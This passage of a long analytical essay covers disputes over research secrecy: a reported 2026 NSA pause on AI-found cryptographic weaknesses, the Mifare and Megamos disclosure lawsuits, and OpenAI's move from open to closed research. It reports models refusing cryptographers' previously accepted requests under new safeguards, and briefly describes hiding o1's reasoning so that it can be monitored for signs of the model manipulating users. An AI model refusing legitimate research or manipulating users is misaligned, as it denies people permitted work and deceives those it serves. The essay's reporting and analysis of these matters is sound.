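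The companies did not mention a pause. They defended looking for weaknesses by saying that "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act", and cited Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They also promised to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

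On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing down technology, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The agency described its work with the companies as protection against foreign spies. It did not say whether it had asked for a pause, as DiMolfetta noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026). A pause at the NSA's request is still the more likely account, because several news organisations reported one and the agency did not directly deny it. However, VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied.

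### Withholding a finding or stopping the search

Goldwasser accepts that researchers should sometimes delay disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to assess and fix a weakness, but she objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that no country or small group of companies can keep a mathematical discovery to itself, and that cryptography became strong through open work and repeated attempts to break it. Goldwasser has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but Davida made much the same argument in 1981 as a university professor.

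Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that code-breaking was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to control who sees such work and when. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. He also raised the old problem of the NSA's two jobs. If the agency saw every discovery first, it could warn the public about a weakness or use it to spy before anyone fixed it.

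Soghoian's argument depends on how far behind the foreign companies are. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic lost nearly two months of research to the pause, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only about 90 days. A gap that short would give defenders little time, because even Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until 2027 to change their own systems. A pause could still help if the greatest danger were theft, because it would leave foreign spies with fewer discoveries to steal.

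Restrictions now also affect people outside the companies. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) describes a rule that Anthropic announced on 8 December. Customers may no longer use Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography or to solve the mathematical problems it depends on. The rule applies even to customers Anthropic has vetted for security work. The company admitted that its safeguards might also block legitimate research, including the design of new cryptography, and expected them to affect fewer than 0.006 percent of sessions on its Opus models. Because cryptographers make up a tiny share of users, that figure doesn't show how much the safeguards will affect them.

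Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, considers the safety concerns legitimate but thinks such limits could be a catastrophe for public research. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions that start-ups and independent researchers will not get, and he fears that academics will leave for AI companies and work in secret. He writes that the NSA "could win the next Crypto War without firing a shot". Grubbs has a stake because he wants to keep a valuable research tool, but he reports that models are already refusing colleagues' requests that they would have accepted weeks earlier.

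### Who gained, and what outsiders could check

| Episode | Who wanted secrecy | Who could gain from it | What outsiders could check at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of DES | The NSA, with IBM's agreement | The NSA, which kept an attack method that other countries might lack | The complete cipher, but not the reasons for its tables |
| University papers, 1977 to 1981 | The NSA, after an employee wrote on his own | The NSA's eavesdroppers and American code makers | The papers, because nearly all of them came out |
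| Elliptic-curve seeds | The NSA gave no explanation | Nobody, if the seeds were innocent | That each seed produced its curve, but not where the seed came from |
| AI findings of 2026 | Reportedly the NSA, with the companies' agreement | Users who need time to switch, the NSA, and perhaps the companies | Almost nothing about the weaknesses |

IBM and the AI companies had less commercial reason for secrecy than AT&T had for its ban. IBM let other manufacturers use its DES patents without payment, and the advantage Coppersmith described belonged to the United States. Anthropic and OpenAI each know that their closest rival also found weaknesses, so keeping the findings secret does little to protect either company's lead over the other. Their decision not to publish their methods is harder to interpret, because describing how a model found such weaknesses could help both attackers and competitors.

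Anthropic also published results that threatened no system in use and withheld those that might, as we would expect from a company worried about harm. But the published results advertised its models, and a company that cared only about business would also have had good reason to grant the NSA's request. The secrecy of December 2026 is therefore weak evidence about the companies' motives.

Specialists will eventually be able to judge the danger, as they did with DES. If the companies publish the weaknesses once most systems have switched to post-quantum cryptography, cryptographers can work out how serious the threat was. If the companies still withhold everything then, protecting users will no longer be a good explanation for the secrecy, except where an eavesdropper may have stored old messages.

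## Chip and car makers go to court to stop university papers, 2008 to 2015

The NSA usually asked cryptographers to keep quiet, but a company whose product relies on a secret cipher can also sue them. Two companies sued after researchers from Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, found weaknesses in their ciphers. In 2008 a Dutch court refused to stop a paper on NXP's Mifare Classic smart card, but in 2013 an English court stopped a paper on a chip that keeps thieves from starting Volkswagens. Both companies argued that publication would help criminals, but they also had flawed products to defend.

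### The Mifare Classic card

People hold a Mifare Classic card near a reader to open a door or pay a fare. London's Oyster card used the chip, and the Netherlands was about to use it for public transport nationwide. NXP said the card had 70 percent of the world market, according to Electronic Payments International (2008).

The card and the reader check each other by proving that they hold the same secret key. NXP kept the cipher used in this check a trade secret. In December 2007 the researchers Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz announced at a hackers' conference in Berlin that they had reconstructed the cipher by studying the chip's circuits, but they held back some details. The electronics news site Evertiq reported that NXP saw no need to change the encryption.

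Radboud University Nijmegen's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* (2008) describes how its researchers worked out the chip's cipher while leaving the chip intact. They made deliberately faulty attempts to log in and analyzed the responses. They also found a cheap way to recover keys, and on 7 March 2008 they copied a working access card. A thief with a portable reader could copy an employee's card by bumping into them. The danger was greatest in buildings where every card had the same key.

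The university told the Dutch government that day because ministries and military bases used the card, and it told NXP two days later. Government code experts confirmed that the attack worked, and the government tightened access to sensitive buildings over the weekend. On 12 March the university warned the public but left out the technical details, which it planned to publish at a conference in October.

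At first, NXP's Dutch director brought the researchers a bottle of wine and proposed that they work together under a confidentiality agreement. Bart Jacobs, the professor who led the group, refused to sign because he wanted to be free to publish and to talk to journalists and members of Parliament. NXP then asked the university to wait until 2010 to publish and warned that it would hold the university responsible for any damage. The university offered to let an arbitrator choose the publication date, but NXP declined and sued in July, according to the Dutch computing magazine Computable.

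NXP argued that knowing the cipher was not enough to carry out an attack, but that criminals would need much less skill once attack software became public. According to Out-Law, a legal news site, NXP also claimed that some customers would need years to change their systems. An NXP executive told Tech Monitor that a software company can issue a fix immediately but a chip maker cannot. The university replied that a ban would violate academic freedom, and that society could benefit from the results only if they became public.

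The court in Arnhem ruled for the university on 18 July. EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* (2008) summarises the court's reasoning. The European Convention on Human Rights protects scientific publication as free expression, so a company that wants to restrict it must show convincingly that there is a pressing social need to do so. The judge found that the university had acted with due care and that informing people about the flaws would help them protect themselves. The judge also found that any damage to NXP would come from the deficient chip it had made, not from the paper.

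The researchers presented the paper in Spain that October. Three of the students had already shown in April that they could restore the balance on an Oyster card and travel on it again. The Dutch research institute TNO had predicted that criminals would not find it worthwhile to fake transport tickets, and the Nijmegen team later conceded that TNO was right. But burglars could also copy access cards, and might leave no trace of the copying.

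### The car immobiliser

An immobiliser stops a car's engine from starting unless it detects the right chip in the key. Many Audis, Fiats, Hondas, Volkswagens and Volvos used the Megamos Crypto chip, which the Swiss company EM Microelectronic made using a secret cipher licensed from the French defence company Thales. Roel Verdult and Flavio Garcia, who had both worked on the Mifare card, began studying the chip with Baris Ege after local police told them that cars were disappearing and nobody could explain how.

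*Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (Verdult, Garcia and Ege, 2015) describes three attacks. Each requires the attacker to get close to both the car and its key, as a parking attendant might.

The first attack exploits the cipher itself. Its secret key is 96 bits long, but its internal state, the numbers it works with at any moment, has only 56 bits. An attacker who records two successful exchanges between a car and its key can search for the state instead of the secret key. There are as many possible states as DES keys, and a specialised computer could try them all within two days.

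The second attack works because many of the chips let anyone overwrite the key 16 bits at a time. Sixteen bits have only 65,536 possible values, so the researchers could find three pieces of the key by trial and calculate the rest. They started several cars this way, and the attack took half an hour. The third attack works on cars whose makers set the first 32 bits of the key to zero. A laptop with a large table prepared in advance could recover such a key in minutes.

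The researchers told EM about the weaknesses in November 2012 and planned to publish in August 2013. Volkswagen learned of the paper only on 23 May. It sued the three authors and their universities, and obtained an emergency ban on publication without notifying them. The lawyer Robert Carolina and the cryptographer Kenneth Paterson give this timeline in a critique of the case, quoted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2013).

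Volkswagen argued that a "sophisticated criminal gang" could use the paper to steal cars, according to IT Pro's *VW gets High Court to ban scientists from revealing luxury car security*. The company asked the court to suppress only the paper's description of the cipher. Engadget's *UK court sides with Volkswagen on security concerns over key pairing* reports that Garcia refused to publish without that description, saying that the public had a right to see the weaknesses in systems it relies on.

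On 25 June, Mr Justice Birss granted an interim ban until a full trial could be held. He recognised the value of academic free speech but weighed it against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars", as quoted in Communications of the ACM. He also had to decide whether the researchers had obtained a trade secret improperly. Trade-secret law allows people to take a chip apart, but the researchers had instead extracted the cipher from Tango Programmer, a product that locksmiths use to make car keys. Birss thought that the product's maker had probably misappropriated the cipher and that the researchers should have realised this.

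Carolina and Paterson found that conclusion hasty. They also pointed out that Birss accepted that people could obtain the cipher legally. Taking the chip apart would have cost about €50,000, which is a lot for a university research group but perhaps not for a gang that steals luxury cars. Tango Programmer cost about €1,000 and had been on sale since at least 2009, according to *Reverse engineering Megamos Crypto?* by cybergibbons. Thieves who bought it would still have had to find the weaknesses that the paper explained, because the product could not recover a car's secret key.

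The authors withdrew the paper, and Verdult gave a conference talk that left out its technical core. To protect their claim to priority, Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2013) published a digital fingerprint of the text, a string of characters that doesn't reveal the contents but that anyone can later use to check whether a copy matches the original. Robert Hooke had used an anagram for the same purpose in 1676.

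Negotiations through lawyers achieved nothing for a long time, but an informal meeting in London in autumn 2014 led to a settlement, as Computable (2015) reports. Volkswagen agreed to publication if the authors removed one sentence, which described part of the chip's calculations. Jacobs said the removal made it harder to reconstruct the whole cipher for misuse but did not affect the science. Verdult and Garcia presented the paper in Washington in August 2015, two years late.

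We can't tell from total car thefts whether the ban prevented any. Police suspected that thieves were using electronic devices to bypass immobilisers before the researchers wrote their paper. In 2011, other researchers had shown how to start cars with keyless entry by relaying the signal from a distant key, which does not require breaking a cipher. To find out whether the ban prevented thefts, someone would have to establish how thieves stole individual cars with Megamos chips before and after August 2015.

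### Why the courts disagreed

The two cases differed clearly in how the researchers had obtained the cipher. The Mifare researchers had worked it out from the card's behaviour, but the English judge thought the car researchers had benefited from someone else's wrongdoing. The severity of the danger does not explain the different rulings, because the Mifare flaw could let intruders into government buildings, which seems at least as serious as car theft.

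The judges also disagreed about who would be responsible for the harm. The Dutch court blamed the company that had sold a weak chip, while Birss concentrated on what thieves might do with the paper. How much warning the companies had mattered too. NXP heard from the university within two days and had seven months before publication. Volkswagen had less than three months, because the researchers had warned the chip's maker but not the car companies. Birss accepted that Volkswagen's late discovery was not the researchers' fault, but still thought they should have agreed to a longer delay.

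Where a company sues can also matter. According to Computable, Volkswagen could sue in an English court because Garcia had moved from Nijmegen to the University of Birmingham. Carolina and Paterson worried that foreign researchers would therefore avoid working with British ones. They expected American courts to be more suspicious of such bans, although in 2008 a judge had temporarily barred MIT students from describing flaws in Boston's transport card. The Christian Science Monitor's *Another RFID smart card vulnerability exposed* mentions that case.

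### Agreeing on a date

In both cases the researchers followed what they called responsible disclosure, now usually known as coordinated disclosure. Researchers who follow this practice give the publication date at the start and offer to help with repairs before then. Carolina and Paterson give the usual delay as six weeks for software and six months for hardware, with longer waits in extreme cases. Researchers often withhold working attack code even after they publish. Verdult and Garcia, for instance, did not release the software they had used to imitate car keys.

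The compromise gives the company time to protect its customers before criminals learn of the flaw, and gives the researchers a date when they can publish and claim credit. The date has to be firm, because a company that can postpone publication indefinitely has little reason to hurry. Birss seems to have missed this when he described responsible disclosure as telling the manufacturer in advance, and dismissed the researchers' appeal to it as "a self-justification". The researchers had been patient by ordinary standards, since they gave EM nine months and six was enough under Dutch government guidelines.

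A fixed date works less well when a product cannot be repaired quickly. A transport company, for example, has to replace millions of cards and their readers. The car chip was even harder to fix. Carmakers could prevent two of the three attacks by choosing better keys and locking the chip's memory, and the researchers understood that the industry had begun to do so, but stopping the first attack required a new cipher. Most cars sold in 2012 would still be on the road years after any deadline a researcher could accept.

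In such cases it may help more to negotiate over what to publish than over when. For example, after one sentence was removed from the car paper, readers could still learn that the cipher was weak and why, but a thief had to do some extra work. However, a missing sentence only slows a capable attacker, and companies have an incentive to call anything embarrassing dangerous. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objects even to well-meant disclosure policies when companies write them, because such policies encourage the belief that a company should decide who may criticise its products.

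The compromise also depends on trust. If researchers expect a company to sue when they warn it about a flaw, they may publish without warning it, sell the flaw, or study something else. After the car case ended, Jacobs said the experience did not encourage researchers to report flaws only to a manufacturer. *Above the Parapets*, a post on the disclose.io blog, cites a 2026 study by Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas that describes how broad anti-hacking laws also discourage good-faith security research.

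### What the lawsuits suggest about motives

| Question | NXP | Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|
| Was the withheld part dangerous or useful to rivals? | Dangerous. Rivals had little use for a broken cipher, but could win over worried customers | Dangerous, and of little use to other carmakers |
| Did seeking secrecy cost the company anything? | Legal fees and bad publicity, but a delay would have protected sales | Legal fees and bad publicity, but the ban postponed awkward questions from customers |
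| Did its reasons stay the same? | Not entirely. It saw no need to change the encryption in the winter, then warned of serious harm in July | Largely. It spoke of theft in 2013 and still wanted part of the cipher removed in 2014 |
| Did informed people with nothing to gain agree? | Government experts confirmed the danger but were content with a delay of some months | Carolina and Paterson accepted that the cipher was weak but doubted that publication was so dangerous |
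| Did it accept a narrower measure? | No. It turned down arbitration over the date | Yes. It asked for cuts from the start, but took more than a year to settle for one sentence |
| Did harm follow publication? | Ticket fraud did not become a criminal business, but copied access cards are harder to trace | Unclear, because thieves had other methods |

NXP's change of position has an innocent explanation, since the German researchers had withheld part of what they knew and the Nijmegen attack was much more practical. Its refusal to go to arbitration is harder to excuse, because an arbitrator could have heard the same evidence about how long customers needed and might have given NXP more time than the university had offered. NXP had introduced a replacement card, Mifare Plus, earlier that year. A longer delay would have let it move customers to the new card before rivals could use the published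 flaws to win them over. The delay would also have protected those customers, so either commercial interest or concern for their security could explain the request for two years.

Volkswagen, which won its case, asked for less than NXP did. It tried to remove the part most useful to a thief but left the researchers free to say that the immobiliser was weak, even though that was most likely to damage its reputation. This suggests it was really concerned about theft. The car industry had been less careful when it chose the chips. Verdult and Garcia (2015), in *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer*, estimated that a better chip would have added a dollar or less to the cost of a car.

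## OpenAI moves from open to closed research, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI withheld its own research, whereas NXP and Volkswagen tried to stop other people from publishing. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit that promised to share its work, and Elon Musk, one of its founders, later sued over the change. The case made thousands of pages of internal records public, so outsiders can compare the reasons OpenAI's leaders gave the public with the ones they gave each other.

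### The founding promise

Elon Musk founded OpenAI with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others. In *Introducing OpenAI*, their announcement of 11 December 2015, they promised that OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and that it would share any patents with the world. They argued that an organisation with no duty to make money could concentrate on benefiting people.

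In private the founders had already discussed exceptions, which they left out of the announcement. Altman told Musk in June 2015 that they would keep discussing which work to open-source, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* recounts that in October he proposed a safety board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI had no product to protect at the time, so these plans are good evidence that the founders really worried about dangerous releases.

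The announcement was also a recruiting tool. Musk told Altman that its whole point was "to attract top talent", and Brockman wanted wording that would appeal to the researchers they hoped to hire. OpenAI needed the help because it paid less than its competitors. In February 2016 Brockman listed its standard offer as a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus, and noted that Facebook had verbally offered one of OpenAI's researchers about $1.25 million a year. Scott Stern's survey of biologists had found that scientists accept lower pay in return for the right to publish, and OpenAI's founders were counting on researchers to make a similar trade.

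### Sutskever's email of January 2016

Three weeks after the announcement, Demis Hassabis, who led Google's DeepMind laboratory, wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem and that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous". He linked to *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay by Scott Alexander, who later wrote *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*.

Like Bostrom in 2017, Alexander argued that publishing every design would remove the head start a careful developer needs for safety work. He worried most about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves from below human ability to far above it too quickly for anyone to correct a mistake.

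Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He accepted that if a hard takeoff happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware. He concluded that as OpenAI got closer to its goal, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from the finished AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

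Critics of AI companies usually suspect a commercial motive for secrecy, but in this email Sutskever gave a safety reason for future secrecy and a commercial reason for being open in the meantime. A columnist for TheWrap overstated the commercial motive in concluding that openness had been "more of a recruiting tactic than a dedication to open source". The founders also wanted to prevent Google from controlling AI alone, and Musk gave that reason in private too. A more serious problem is that Sutskever did not say how anyone would know when AI was close enough to justify secrecy, so OpenAI could make that judgement whenever it liked, including when secrecy had become profitable.

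OpenAI itself published the email after Musk sued. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) quoted it to show that Musk had known the mission did not require open-sourcing the most advanced AI. The quotation in the main text stops just before the words about recruitment, but the company also released the email itself.

The founders kept the safety exception secret only briefly. In March 2016 Brockman drafted a reply to a fact checker from the magazine *Wired*, who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He wrote that this was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. He did not mention recruitment. In May he told Musk that OpenAI did not object to companies keeping AI proprietary and might one day earn revenue itself.

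### The Charter

In its Charter of 9 April 2018, OpenAI said it was still publishing most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The Charter gave no commercial reason for publishing less.

OpenAI's leaders had heard a commercial reason to publish less about two months earlier. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had since moved to Tesla, warned Musk that OpenAI could not afford to compete seriously with Google. He wrote that continuing to publish might help Google "for free", because Google could easily copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale. Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever and Brockman with his approval and proposed that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla. They refused, and Musk left the board that month. They may still have accepted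 Karpathy's point about publishing, but the messages made public do not show whether they did.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI first acted on its forecast with GPT-2, a language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI trained it on about 8 million web pages, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, published on 14 February 2019, showed that GPT-2 could continue a news story or a piece of fiction for several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI released the smallest version of the model and a paper on the method, but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code.

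OpenAI warned that people could use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords. It then released the model in stages, from smaller to larger versions, while it watched for misuse. Researchers at Cornell University meanwhile asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the four versions.

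| Parameters | Release date in 2019 | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 14 February | Not tested |
| 355 million | Early May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 20 August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 5 November | 6.91 |

The scores rose by 0.65 points between the second and third versions but by only 0.19 between the third and fourth. OpenAI took the smaller gain as a reason to release the largest model, reasoning that it would add little to what people could already do with the previous one. In an earlier test by the Cornell team's Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. Readers can find an article credible without changing their minds, so these tests could not show how much harm fake articles would do.

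OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the largest model's text, but the company did not think this was enough to rely on detection alone. For example, if 100 of 10,000 articles were machine-written and the detector wrongly flagged 5 percent of the human-written ones, it would catch 95 machine-written articles but also flag 495 human-written ones, so about five in six flags would be wrong.

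On 22 August, before the nine months of restrictions ended, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen released their own version of the model, with 1.5 billion parameters. They had just finished master's degrees at Brown University and had no experience with language models. They rebuilt the training data from public web links, adapted code that other researchers had published, and used about $50,000 worth of free computing from Google. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced a similar release that summer but called it off after talking to OpenAI and others. He came to think that researchers should make a habit of caution before the stakes were higher. His version also turned out to be weaker than he had believed.

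In the final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Irene Solaiman, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and colleagues wrote that people on public forums had discussed misusing GPT-2, but that their monitoring had found no evidence there that anyone had done it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had trained the model further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, which showed that misuse was possible. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not see every threat.

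### A false alarm or a rehearsal?

Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Anima Anandkumar, who directed AI research at the chip maker Nvidia, accused the company of spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing its work. Hugh Zhang argued in the online magazine *The Gradient* that wide access can protect the public, just as people learned to distrust photographs once they knew about Photoshop. OpenAI had also let journalists try the model before most researchers could, which made the warning look like publicity.

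The replication partly supported the critics by showing that anyone with about $50,000 and the published paper could build the model. The restrictions therefore mostly hindered people without money, including many academics, while a government running a propaganda campaign could easily have paid. But nobody published a full-sized copy for six months, which gave researchers time to test the smaller versions and build detectors.

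Sceptics also noticed the timing. On 11 March 2019, less than four weeks after the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI set up a company that could take money from investors and pay its first backers up to 100 times their investment, with any further profit going to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Trial exhibits show that Altman had sent Musk the proposed terms for investors on 31 August 2018, months before the announcement, so the danger of GPT-2 did not prompt the new structure. But OpenAI was preparing to raise money when it announced a model supposedly too dangerous to release, and such a model may have impressed investors.

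The claim that OpenAI was protecting a product is harder to defend, because it sold nothing based on GPT-2 and released the full model eight months after creating its profit-making company. OpenAI also said from the start that it was unsure whether withholding the model was right at that time. It called the decision an experiment because it expected AI researchers to need rules about publication eventually. Trying such rules on a fairly weak model makes sense, since a mistake would do little harm. But researchers who remember GPT-2 as a false alarm may be slower to believe the next warning.

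### From released models to a paid service

OpenAI published the size and design of its next model, GPT-3, in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. This time OpenAI did not release the weights. Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's answer, an arrangement known as an API. OpenAI said it chose this arrangement because the revenue would pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and the company could respond more easily to misuse.

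The last reason has merit, and Amodei made the same point to the Senate in 2023. But keeping the weights private also suited a company that wanted to charge for access. In September 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the model, and Musk wrote publicly that this seemed like "the opposite of open". Altman texted him in October that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind without many billions of dollars, and that Microsoft was the best way to get the money "with the least compromise". Musk advised him to at least change OpenAI's name.

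### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI described how it had built GPT-3 but stopped doing so with GPT-4. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023, it gave the model's test results and discussed its risks over almost 100 pages, but withheld the model's size, design, hardware, training data and training method. It cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It planned to share more details with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

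Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic objected in particular to the secrecy about training data. He argued that people who want to use a model need to know what it learned from to judge where it might be biased or unreliable. Disclosing the data might have exposed OpenAI to copyright claims, which would be a third reason for secrecy.

Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the decision to the journalist James Vincent the day after the release. He said that GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a long time to develop, and that many other companies wanted to do the same. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change. Asked about the training data, he said it was a kind of technology, withheld for much the same reason as the model's size.

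Sutskever's ranking of the two reasons is believable because it made OpenAI look worse. A company using safety purely as a cover would not have its chief scientist say that competition mattered more. Sutskever also had a large financial interest in OpenAI's lead. Heath reports in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* that messages from November 2023 suggest his shares were worth about $4 billion.

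Sutskever also told Vincent that OpenAI's earlier openness had been a mistake: "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that nobody should open-source an extremely powerful AI, and predicted that this would be obvious to everybody within a few years. His argument fits the safety reasoning in his 2016 email. But in that email he had called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" for the time being and presented sharing less later as part of the plan, whereas in 2023 he described the shift as a change of mind.

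OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but delayed its release for months to test and correct it. In the report's section on risks, OpenAI wrote that it had asked forecasters how the launch might speed up a race between AI companies. They predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly would reduce that danger. OpenAI went ahead in March 2023, when its chatbot ChatGPT had already prompted Google to rush out a competitor. Withholding the training method may also have slowed the race, but it protected OpenAI's lead, whereas waiting would have put that lead at risk.

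### Hidden reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Customers saw only a summary of the reasoning, and OpenAI explained why in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). The company hoped to check the full reasoning for warning signs, such as the model working out how to manipulate a user. Developers can rely on such signs only if they don't train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, because that training might teach it to leave them out. But without the training, the reasoning may contain offensive or dangerous passages, which OpenAI did not want to show customers.

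OpenAI also named user experience and "competitive advantage" among its reasons. Secrecy has competitive value because a rival could otherwise collect thousands of worked-out solutions and train its own model to imitate them.

OpenAI wanted to leave the reasoning unpolished so that it could monitor it, but the company could do that without hiding the reasoning from everyone else. The safety case for hiding it depends on what the raw text contains and on whether public embarrassment would push the company to clean it up. Secrecy also harms safety, because outsiders who see only a summary cannot check whether the model's stated reasons match its answer. The programmer Simon Willison objected that people who build software on such models need to see how the models reach their answers. OpenAI also charged developers for each token of the hidden text. Outside evaluators sometimes saw more, on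 terms that OpenAI set.

### A return to open weights

OpenAI became more open again when competition changed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model that showed its reasoning. Altman then said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history and needed a different open-source strategy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that DeepSeek was only part of the reason, because business customers increasingly wanted the flexibility and transparency of open models.

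In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of its gpt-oss models to run more safety tests. Altman noted that nobody could take the weights back once they were out. On 5 August it released the two models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger has about 117 billion parameters. Anyone could download, modify and sell the models, but OpenAI kept the training data secret.

Before the release, OpenAI's researchers imitated an attacker by training the larger model further to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Even after this training, the model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. Compared with other developers' open models, it added a little to what people could do in biology but did not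 substantially advance the frontier. This was a much more direct test of the danger than anything OpenAI had done for GPT-2, although OpenAI was testing a product it wanted to release.

The gpt-oss models show their raw reasoning to whoever runs them, and OpenAI advised developers to filter it before making it public. That advice is consistent with what OpenAI had said about o1, but it could have let developers see o1's reasoning under the same advice. One difference is that the open models were weaker than OpenAI's best product, so a rival had less to gain by copying them. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5, a stronger model, and kept its weights secret.

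### What OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2022

In 2022 OpenAI considered releasing an open language model but did not, according to messages from the lawsuit. Stability AI, a much smaller company, had become popular with developers that year through an image generator that anybody could download. On 1 October Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on a home computer, and to do it before "Stability or someone else" did. Willison (2026) reproduced the email, in which Altman wrote that such releases discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

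Sutskever sent colleagues a message the same year about treating open source as a "side show". He was uneasy because OpenAI was "def not going far enough to really hurt stability", meaning the rival company, according to the full message quoted by Heath. Quoted alone, "side show" could suggest instead that he wanted OpenAI to return to its founding ideals.

Mira Murati, a senior executive who became OpenAI's chief technology officer that year, answered that she wanted to bring the technology to as many people as possible and help set standards for developers, but also to keep OpenAI's lead and reduce competition. She objected, however, to rushing out a model within weeks merely because Stability might release a similar one.

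These messages show that OpenAI's leaders saw openness as a way to hurt competitors. A company can weaken a smaller rival by giving away what the rival hopes to sell, while keeping its own best model private. The messages do not show that OpenAI's safety concerns were insincere. Even someone who feared later models may have thought it safe to give away a model at the level of GPT-3, which was already two years old. In public, Altman gave a safety reason for keeping open models behind commercial ones. He said developers could use the delay to learn the technology's limits and make it safe, according to The Decoder.

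| Date | Reasons in public | Reasons in private |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Share research so that everyone benefits | Attract researchers, while the board approves dangerous releases |
| January to March 2016 | Brockman's draft for *Wired*: share now, but perhaps not dangerous technology | Share now for recruitment, and less later for safety |
| February to April 2018 | The Charter: safety and security will reduce publishing | Karpathy, by then at Tesla: open research may help Google for free |
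| 2020 | Selling access pays for research, suits a large model and limits misuse | OpenAI needs Microsoft's billions to compete with DeepMind |
| 2022 to 2023 | Safety is a reason for open models to lag, and for secrecy about GPT-4, but competition matters more | An open model could discourage rivals and make it harder for them to raise money |

Musk's and OpenAI's lawyers chose many of these messages because they helped one side, so they are not a fair sample of what OpenAI's leaders discussed. For example, the exhibits The Verge had listed by 1 May 2026 include no discussion of the decision to withhold GPT-2.

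### The trial

Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024, complaining that it had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI answered that he was attacking a competitor, since he had started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. In its court filing, OpenAI (2025) said he had left because the other founders would not give him control or merge OpenAI with Tesla.

In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed Musk's case against OpenAI to go to trial. Musk claimed that he had donated on two conditions, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. The judge thought the evidence for this was unclear, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Musk had weakened his claim about the first condition in 2016, when he wrote "Yup" to agree that OpenAI need not share its science.

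The trial began in late April and lasted three weeks. Two former board members testified about doubts over Altman's truthfulness, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. One of them, Tasha McCauley, had said in an earlier deposition that the board briefly dismissed Altman in 2023 partly because he had not told it about ChatGPT before the release, or about a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without review by the joint safety board. In closing arguments, Musk's lawyer accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves while failing to open-source their technology or put safety first, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

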